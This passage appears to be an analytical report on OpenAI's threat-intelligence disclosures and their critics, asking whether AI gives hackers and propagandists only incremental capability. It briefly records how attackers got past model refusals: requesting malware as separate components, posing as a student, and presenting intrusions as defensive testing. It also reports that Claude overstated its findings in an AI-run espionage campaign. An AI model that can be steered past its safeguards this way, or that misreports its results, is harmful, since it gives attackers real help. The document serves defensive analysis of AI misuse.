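# Does AI give threat actors only incremental capability? OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports and their critics

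## What OpenAI concluded and what "incremental" means

Since February 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published threat-intelligence reports on hackers, propagandists and scammers who used its models and whose accounts it then closed. Security researchers call such users threat actors, meaning people or groups who use computers or media to attack, defraud or covertly manipulate others. By October 2025, the reports had covered over 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Influence operations are deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

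For most of the series, OpenAI broadly concluded that its models made threat actors faster but did not let them do anything new. The wording of that conclusion has changed over time, and some of the changes matter.

### How a case gets into a report

OpenAI's own investigators write the reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the October 2025 edition, lists six authors. Two of them, Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman, usually speak to the press. Nimmo is principal investigator on the intelligence and investigations team, and Flossman leads threat intelligence engineering, according to Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’*.

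Many of OpenAI's cases start with a lead from outside the company. All three hacking cases in its October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations*, began with a tip. In one, an outside security team noticed a suspected Chinese group emailing malware to OpenAI staff. OpenAI then examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts using it. Other leads have come from Meta's published reports, and some cases began with OpenAI's own detection systems. Investigators review the prompts and answers, using ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarize them. They ban the accounts, pass technical traces to other companies, and publish some of the cases.

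A typical case study has four parts. "Actor" covers who seems to be behind the accounts and how sure OpenAI is. "Behavior" covers what those people did, on ChatGPT and elsewhere. "Completions" is OpenAI's word for what the models produced. OpenAI adapted these three from a scheme of actor, behavior and content that it credits to Graphika, a firm that studies online networks.

In the fourth part, "impact", an influence operation gets a rating on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A hacking case usually gets a sentence instead, on whether the model gave the attackers anything they could not have found elsewhere. Most of the evidence for the "incremental" conclusion about hacking is in those sentences.

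### The wording from 2024 to 2026

The word "incremental" goes back to the first disclosure, which OpenAI and Microsoft made jointly on 14 February 2024. Microsoft's analysts had been watching the infrastructure of known hacking groups and shared their findings with OpenAI. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming.

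In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offers "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people can already do with "publicly available, non-AI powered tools". This result came from tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI had conducted with outside security experts before the disclosure. OpenAI described the five groups' activity as "consistent with" that result. The line under the article's headline drops the distinction between the tests and the groups' activity, and presents the limited capabilities simply as "our findings".

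Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) also used the word "incremental", but for the attackers' behavior. The company wanted to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known groups, which its analysts saw treating AI as "another productivity tool". Neither company had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques result from this, and their joint research had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. So from the first day the word covered two claims, that the tool adds little and that its users had not tried much yet. The second could stop being true if attackers tried more, even if the tool stayed the same.

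OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published that May, dealt only with influence operations and judged them by a different measure, the audience they gained. It found that five operations had not "meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" through OpenAI's services, and it rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Those findings concern results. OpenAI was, if anything, less dismissive about capability than before, saying the operators had produced more text, with fewer language errors, "than would have been possible for the human operators alone".

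In October 2024 OpenAI used both measures together, saying it had no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in threat actors' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. It again relied on model testing, this time its assessment that GPT-4o did not materially advance the exploitation of real-world software flaws.

OpenAI gave a separate verdict on each of the three hacking cases in that report, and the verdicts differ slightly. For the Iranian group STORM-0817, it repeated the February formula of limited, incremental capabilities *beyond* public non-AI tools. For CyberAv3ngers, another Iranian group, it described the capabilities as "already achievable" with such tools. Read literally, the first verdict allows a small addition to what public tools offer and the second allows none. OpenAI probably did not intend a contrast, since it presents both as in line with its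 earlier findings, but readers of the series have been able to take either claim from it.

Through the first half of 2025 the conclusion still appeared, but mainly in individual cases. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), opens with a summary that makes no general statement about capability. In a case potentially linked to North Korea, however, OpenAI wrote that the model's answers "either did not offer any novel capability or were refusals". The fullest statement in the June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is about accounts tied to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The investigators found no evidence that the models gave these groups "novel capabilities or directions" that they could not have got from "multiple publicly available resources". In another June case, a Russian-speaking malware developer had used ChatGPT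 to try to speed up the work, and OpenAI judged the malware's features "not particularly novel".

OpenAI stated this conclusion most strongly in October 2025. On hacking, it reported "no evidence of new tactics" and no evidence that its models had supplied "novel offensive capabilities". Across all types of misuse, the banned actors were building AI into their existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. One Chinese-language phishing group had sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". Nimmo and colleagues wrote in the web summary that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

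Flossman made the strongest claim, on a call with reporters before publication. He said that "across every case that we disrupted" the team had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", Scripps News reported. On the same call, Nimmo repeated a phrase from the year before, "evolution, not revolution", and added that in AI "evolution moves fast".

The opening summary of OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), no longer includes a sentence about novel capabilities. The report's table of contents lists scams, influence operations and an attempt to target American officials and analysts, but no hacking case. OpenAI instead observed that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, so AI content did not appear to be "the decisive factor" in engagement.

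OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two influence campaigns that achieved no "meaningful breakout" and makes no general claim about capability. The October report is also about influence operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators used AI alongside more traditional tactics. The much-quoted conclusion about hacking therefore dates from October 2025 and rests on models available by then.

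### Efficiency, uplift and novelty

Flossman's contrast has two sides, efficiency gains and new capabilities. The argument about AI misuse needs three terms.

An *efficiency gain* lets an actor do something it could already do, but faster, more cheaply or with fewer errors. For example, STORM-0817 saved time by asking ChatGPT to help debug Android malware it was already writing.

*Skill uplift* means letting an actor do something that others could already do but that actor could not. For example, a fraudster who has never written code might use a chatbot to make a working password stealer, a kind of tool criminals have had for decades.

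A *novel capability* lets an actor do what no comparable actor could do without AI. Suppose a gang of five uses AI to break into a thousand companies over a weekend, studying each network and adapting to its defenses. No gang of that size could do this without AI, however skilled its members.

Efficiency gains, uplift and novelty differ in their point of comparison. An efficiency gain is relative to the same actor's earlier performance, uplift is relative to more skilled actors, and novelty is relative to every similar actor working without AI. "Not new capabilities" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies to whom they would be new. A tool could give old techniques to ten thousand beginners without producing any that a security analyst would call new.

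Some of OpenAI's observations are hard to classify for this reason. In October 2024 OpenAI described an operation called A2Z, which used OpenAI's models to run around 150 social media accounts that commented in many languages. The investigators noted that before AI, work on that scale "would likely have required a large team of trolls". If the people behind A2Z could have hired such a team, the model saved them wages, but if not, it let them do something they could not do before. The case study does not establish which was true, and people using a two-way contrast do not have to ask.

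### The public-resource baseline

OpenAI judges whether a model gave an actor anything new by asking whether the actor could have got the same help from publicly available sources. This test can be called a *public-resource baseline*. For example, CyberAv3ngers asked ChatGPT for the default password of an industrial controller. The answer adds nothing by this measure because, as OpenAI pointed out, an attacker would once have found that kind of information with a search engine.

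The baseline measures only whether help was available, so it leaves out how long a given person would have needed to find it, understand it and make the pieces work together. An answer that matches the baseline exactly can still save an expert a week, or keep a beginner going when he would otherwise have given up.

OpenAI's basis for comparison has also changed. In February 2024 it compared GPT-4 with public tools that were "non-AI powered". The wording that became standard in 2025 refers instead to "multiple publicly available resources", without excluding AI tools. Those resources can include other companies' chatbots and freely downloadable models. If they are counted, the baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better model, and a company could truthfully report that its product adds nothing beyond public resources while both improve quickly. The wording permits this reasoning, though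 nothing in the case studies suggests that OpenAI's investigators use it.

Many of the requests they have to judge are *gray-zone requests*, such as a translation or a code fix, which are harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into this zone. In one case, the model refused when a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for malicious code outright, so he asked for components: a routine to read stored browser passwords, a script to send files through a Telegram bot, and code to convert one program format into another. The model wrote them, and he likely put them together elsewhere.

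Such components are not inherently malicious on their own, and programmers can find equivalents in public. OpenAI says it therefore looks for abuse in patterns of behavior rather than in isolated exchanges. It still reaches its usual conclusion that the developer gained no novel capabilities beyond what public resources offer.

### From OpenAI's cases to a claim about AI

OpenAI's claim, with its qualifiers, is modest. It covers only OpenAI's own models, not AI in general, and only actors whom OpenAI identified and banned. It usually takes the form "we found no evidence that", and the investigators often add that they cannot verify what happened off their platform. The claim is also limited to what OpenAI knew at the time. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) presents that October's report as "a snapshot of our understanding". In June 2025 OpenAI described itself as "only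 one part of the world of AI" and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic for a fuller picture.

The general thesis leaves all of this out and holds that AI, whoever makes it, gives threat actors only incremental capability. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, came close to this thesis in its coverage of the October 2025 report. It described attackers' use of AI to automate and enhance established hacking methods, rather than create new ones, as a "long-running theme". Flossman also generalized, moving from ChatGPT accounts to AI as a whole within a few sentences. After discussing the cases his team disrupted, he called them a reminder that AI "can help bad actors at the margins", as quoted by Scripps News.

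Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which nobody in the series spells out. Here "provider" means a company that runs an AI model and can see how its customers use it:

1. The cases a provider sees are representative of serious misuse.
2. In those cases the models gave the actors nothing beyond public resources.
3. Help of that kind is only an efficiency gain.
4. Efficiency gains change the threat only modestly.

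Therefore, AI gives threat actors only incremental capability.

OpenAI's hacking cases are evidence for premise 2, and Flossman's remark supplies premise 3. Whoever generalizes has to supply premise 1, since OpenAI calls its own view partial. The Breakout Scale ratings, which measure results, give premise 4 some support for influence operations, but the hacking cases have no comparable scale.

One premise can also be false without the others being false. If premise 1 is false, premise 2 may still correctly describe every account OpenAI has banned. If premise 3 is false, some of the help that OpenAI classified as efficiency was skill uplift. If premise 4 is false, attackers may have gained only speed and still be far more dangerous than before.

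## Influence operations: AI content and how far it spread

The second premise, that the models gave threat actors nothing beyond public resources, is harder to check for propagandists than for hackers, because OpenAI mostly judges influence operations by how far they spread. An operation's rating on the Breakout Scale does not show whether AI helped it.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Nimmo, now at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He wanted a measure that investigators could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* lists six categories:

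1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

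An analyst can use this scale to rate an operation "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020). This makes the scale practical, but a rating describes only where content spread, not how many people saw it or whether it changed their minds. A video that 60,000 people watch but nobody shares can belong in Category 2, while one politician's remark can lift an operation to Category 5.

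*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout scale suits operations that try to go viral but works badly for those that don't need a wide audience. In April 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed an operation of the second kind, in which fake personas promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic said such cases called for new measures centered on "relationship building and community integration". If AI turns out to be most useful for winning trust in small groups, Breakout ratings will mostly fail to capture that.

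### Cases with small audiences

Operation "Stop News" used a lot of AI but attracted few followers. It came from Russia, looked like the work of a marketing company, and ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts, asked for video scripts, and had the scripts translated into French. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. Some scripts ended up on channels fronted by an AI-generated newsreader.

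The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100 each. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them.

OpenAI had put Stop News in Category 3 a year earlier, largely because several British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2. The original mistake is understandable because, to an outsider, planted content looks much like content a site chose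 to publish.

A video caption contained a French grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation, and OpenAI inferred that nobody with French skills had proofread it. These operators may therefore have been using ChatGPT to publish in a language they could not check. That would be a small gain in skill, but free translation websites offer much the same help, so it does not contradict premise 2.

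OpenAI came closest to testing that premise directly in a Chinese case from the same month. The operators of "Nine–emdash Line" mass-produced posts attacking Vietnam, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy movement. They also used ChatGPT for research, such as finding niche forums and lists of common Tibetan names. Because the answers resembled what a search engine would return, OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) concluded that AI gave the group greater convenience, "but not necessarily a greater capability". That conclusion covers only the research, not the mass-produced posts. Most of those posts got little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts, which left it in Category 2. Part of the network kept running on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, so the operators either could do without AI or found another supplier.

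The two China-linked campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 did no better. In one, accounts posing as Americans complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills, an issue in which OpenAI has its own interest. In the other, accounts posted cartoons and comments against US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI placed the tariff campaign in Category 1, and CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the pair. The data center group was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company. OpenAI found that the group had also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. A rating based on audience reaction cannot measure this kind of help with running an operation.

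In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia and claimed a long list of distinguished experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor listed on the site, said she had no association with it. The institute rejects the accusation that it is not a genuine think tank.

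ChatGPT played only a small part in this, mainly writing social media posts that promoted the site. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them under the wrong author's name. The operators could still fill a website with respectable prose by copying it. Typical posts drew few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation overall at the lower end of Category 3.

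### Dark Clark: a high rating with little AI

In October 2026, OpenAI rated the Russian operation "Dark Clark" a 5 and the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" a 4. Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

Dark Clark worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operation centered on the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Publicly, the center studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and these employees produced most of the center's original material themselves, as Antoniuk reported. OpenAI called this "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted.

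The Russians mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork. They had it write reports on their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Dark Clark's staff also asked for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but making fakes with AI was a minority of the workload. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes how the operators of an earlier Chinese campaign, "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own operation.

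Some of the operation's fakes did spread. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

The top rating seems to rest on a different episode, in Peru. In their internal reports, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event happened. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest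 an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. According to NPR, that public response is why OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found.

No step in that chain obviously needed a language model. The operators impersonated an official body, a school believed them, and journalists and a politician spread the story. OpenAI compared the think tank to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI makes propaganda spread, despite its rating of 5. Part of the account also comes from what the operators told their bosses, and OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for some events they did not cause. The Peruvian and Polish reports make this episode more believable than their other boasts.

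Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that the "Russian underlings" had wanted a shortcut and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

### Bogus Bylines: help that got articles published

The Iranian operators used AI much more directly to reach their audience. They invented seven journalists, most or all of them supposedly Western, and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, and the pace picked up after war broke out between the United States and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

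The outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR named the Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 of the articles, and Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Few readers reacted to the articles, and the operation's separate batches of social media comments, in English and Persian, also attracted little attention. So the Category 4 rating is based on the articles' appearance in real publications and doesn't measure how many people read them.

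OpenAI's summary of both October cases describes an efficiency gain. Its investigators were struck most by how the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

Linvill disagreed about the Iranians. He told NPR that AI "was valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut" because it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation like this would have struggled a lot more a few years ago.

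These two judgments are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Planting articles under false names is an old technique, so Bogus Bylines was not novel. But if the group could not previously write English that an editor would accept, then ChatGPT gave it skill uplift, and "easier" is too weak. Linvill's view is an expert's estimate, and nobody has published the group's rejected pitches from before it had AI, which would help test it. The Middle East Monitor is a better example for him than Daily Kos, where the articles appeared in a community section that anyone can post in without staff review.

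If Linvill is right, premise 2 could technically still hold, because the Iranians could have hired a ghostwriter or used another company's chatbot, and both count as publicly available. But premise 3, that help of this kind is only an efficiency gain, would be weaker.

### Google's finding

Google's threat analysts, who study both misuse of the company's Gemini models and propaganda on the open internet, reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that influence operators used AI for research, writing, translation and coding, but that this had not created "breakthrough capabilities" for their campaigns. The analysts had not found the generated content in the wild, so their conclusion rests more on what operators asked Gemini to do than on how they used the output.

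The same analysts did see progress in two areas, software that supports the operators' work and AI-generated audio. They suspect voice cloning in "Operation Overload", a pro-Russian campaign that takes a real journalist's video report and splices in false footage with a voice that closely matches the journalist's. Google treats this as an improvement on an established tactic, since the campaign had long borrowed the branding of news organizations. That describes the tactic fairly, but imitating a particular reporter convincingly once required a gifted mimic, so here too the improvement may do more than save time.

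Operation Overload also promotes its fakes by email, an old-fashioned method. It asks hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers to investigate whether its own content is real, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Case studies of banned accounts seldom show what the same people achieved without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines an operation where that comparison was possible. Linvill is one of the four researchers, so his remarks on the Iranian case and this study are not fully independent.

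DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian propaganda network. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. That day the site began running reworded versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and one article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes showed the operators had asked for a cynical tone toward NATO, or for a slant in favor of Republicans. They also had AI score candidate stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to run.

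The researchers had downloaded the site's archive before the operation became public. They analyzed all 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This figure is conservative in one respect, because the baseline excludes the two months before the switch, when output had slumped.

The range of subjects also widened, with a standard measure of topic diversity, averaged over the articles, rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Before AI, the operators had depended on a few sites that already shared their slant, but with AI they could take a neutral story from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian-language one, and add the slant themselves.

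The researchers ran a survey experiment to test whether the propaganda got worse as output grew and broadened. People judged articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and the site seemed no less credible to readers.

This is the best evidence available on what AI adds to a real influence operation, and most of it suggests that AI made the operation more efficient. The site did what it had done before, in greater volume and without a loss of quality. Its new ability to re-slant any story is harder to classify, because human editors could have done the same, but perhaps not these operators at that pace. The researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They compared the persuasiveness of the AI articles with that of articles the site had copied, so their result means that GPT-3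 matched the partisan writers whose work the site had been stealing.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result for the same generation of models. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles by GPT-3, and measured how much they agreed with the claims. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. They were more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the prompts or picked the best outputs, and under certain conditions they matched the real propaganda. Neither study covers current models, which write far better than GPT-3, so both probably understate how persuasive AI propaganda can now be.

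DC Weekly's success in reaching readers owed little to how much it published. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the yacht story, among them members of the US Congress. By Nimmo's definitions, that would merit at least Category 5. This was in 2023, three years before OpenAI first gave an operation that rating. But Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, and think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real.

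The main effect of cheap backdrops may be to increase the number of operations. OpenAI thought Stop News, Bogus Bylines and the data center campaign looked like commercial work. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI is lowering the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to sell such services. If he is right, part of AI's effect would be more campaigns, most of them still in Category 1 or 2. Ratings of individual cases would not show that increase.

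## Hacking: from faster routine work to AI-run attacks

Hackers' requests are often specific enough that an investigator can check whether the same code or advice was already public. OpenAI checked this in its three hacking cases of October 2025 and concluded that it was, which looks right for most of the help it described. Over the next year, though, other companies reported attacks in which AI systems did much of the work themselves, which no manual or code library can do.

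### OpenAI's three cases

The Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for components was already skilled. OpenAI found that many of his prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, though he also used the model for chores such as generating passwords in bulk. ChatGPT refused when he asked directly for a keylogger, which secretly records typing, or for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. His case is an efficiency gain, because criminals like him have long stolen passwords and cryptocurrency, and someone who could debug this code could probably have written it without ChatGPT, but more slowly.

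The Korean-language operators used each account for a narrow job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. They also worked on password-stealing scripts and on phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in that campaign. Many of the requests were programming questions that could have served legitimate or malicious purposes, and OpenAI mentions no particular refusals. Here too, the help appears to have made the operators' work more efficient.

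The China-linked group targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered its programmers competent but unsophisticated. They discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic but used a single key that never changed. Their other main use of ChatGPT was to write polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics and conference organizers, with vocabulary adjusted for the region.

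OpenAI concluded that these operators valued "speed and localization rather than new offensive capability". Speed is an efficiency gain, but localization may not be. If nobody in the group could write a convincing formal letter in Japanese, ChatGPT gave it a skill it lacked. A hired translator could have done the same, so the help is still not a new capability under the public-resource baseline.

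The group also researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to pick targets from web pages and write a tailored email to each. OpenAI could not tell whether the group built such a system.

### Google and Microsoft up to early 2026

Google at first took much the same position as OpenAI. In January 2025, its analysts found that hackers were using Gemini for productivity rather than for novel capabilities. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

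GTIG listed five malware families, three of which it had seen in operations. The most important was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. Microsoft calls this group Forest Blizzard, and it was one of the five groups in the February 2024 disclosure. PROMPTSTEAL queried a freely downloadable Chinese model for commands to gather system information and copy documents, then ran whatever the model returned, whereas most malware has its commands built in. This was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

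But a programmer could have written those commands in advance. PROMPTSTEAL did an existing task in a new way, which is not a novel capability by the definitions used here. Another of the five, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to use Gemini to keep rewriting its own code to avoid detection, but it was unfinished and could not yet compromise a network.

Two less prominent cases in the same report are better evidence of skill uplift. A suspected Chinese hacker used Gemini to work on cloud systems and other technology that he did not know well. GTIG classed this as "productivity vs. novel capabilities", a two-way choice that doesn't cover someone learning to attack an unfamiliar system. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, moved from public tools to custom malware and used Gemini for the research, sometimes posing as a student to get past refusals. GTIG called the move "an evolution in the group's capability".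 The group also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and the server's encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

In February 2026 Google sounded more cautious again, saying it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is compatible with the November announcement, since attackers can adopt new tools without becoming much more capable.

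Microsoft's evidence was similar. Its 2025 Digital Defense Report said that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard ones. Those figures match a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, in which emails by human experts also reached 54%. AI had therefore matched skilled writers but not surpassed them, which is still skill uplift for a gang without such a writer. In March 2026 Microsoft's analysts still described AI mainly as a force multiplier for producing text, code and media, with people choosing the targets and deciding when to attack. They had seen early experiments with AI agents but no use of them at scale.

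### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025, about a month after OpenAI's strongest statement of the incremental view, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against around thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. In an agentic attack like this one, an AI system chooses and carries out several steps of an intrusion itself while a human sets the goal or supervises.

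According to Anthropic, people picked the targets and built a framework that divided the attack into small tasks. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. To get Claude to do this, the operators presented the work as defensive testing for a security company. They stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to exploitation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

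Some security researchers doubted this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders could use to check the story or search their own networks.

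Beaumont's objection is partly fair, since Anthropic itself said that the group relied mostly on common open-source tools. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret, because a count of tasks doesn't measure their difficulty, and the few decisions left to people may have been the most important. Later cases of AI-run intrusions make Anthropic's basic account more plausible but don't confirm that figure.

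A Chinese intelligence agency could have attacked thirty organizations without AI by assigning more people, so this was an efficiency gain, but it was far larger than the help OpenAI described. The case also shows a weakness in the public-resource baseline, because the attackers received finished work rather than answers they could have looked up. Premise 2 fails in this case if the comparison is with "non-AI powered" tools, as in OpenAI's February 2024 wording. It could hold under the later wording, but only if other AI agents count as public resources.

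### A previously unknown flaw

In May 2026, Google reported the first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but its discovery may have prevented that.

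The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool that Google did not name. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a logic error, a built-in assumption of trust that let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Conventional automated scanners can miss such errors because the program doesn't crash.

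The evidence for AI's involvement was largely the script's style. It was tidy and full of textbook comments explaining each step, which human exploit writers rarely bother with, according to the blog Hive Security. This is decent evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for the code. HotHardware credits the models with both, but Google's summary says only that the exploit was developed with AI. Direct proof is rare in such cases. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls proving AI use in an attack "operationally difficult", and its own investigators proved it in one case because the attackers had left their development framework on a device.

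If a model did find the flaw, premise 2 is false for this case on any reading, because no one can look up an unpublished flaw. Finding it would still not be a novel capability, since skilled people find zero-days without AI. Whether the model provided uplift or efficiency depends on whether these criminals already had someone with that skill.

### AI agents in live attacks

Google's September 2026 report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, described a real intrusion that used AI agents. A suspected criminal, apparently seeking money, broke into an organization's cloud systems and built a group of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. The agents scanned for passwords and other login credentials and fixed their own errors. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reported that they collected thousands of credentials in under six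 hours.

ITPro wrote that the agents let this attacker work at a speed and scale usually associated with larger, better-funded groups. That makes the case fairly clear skill uplift, though the attacker had to know enough to break in and prepare the instructions. It could be a novel capability if no lone criminal could have matched it with conventional scanning software, but nobody has published that comparison, and criminals have long used scripts to steal credentials in bulk. Google said at the time that it had not seen an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

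That changed two months later, when Google said in a statement with its November report that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (quoted in Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The main evidence was a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. They found it on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet.

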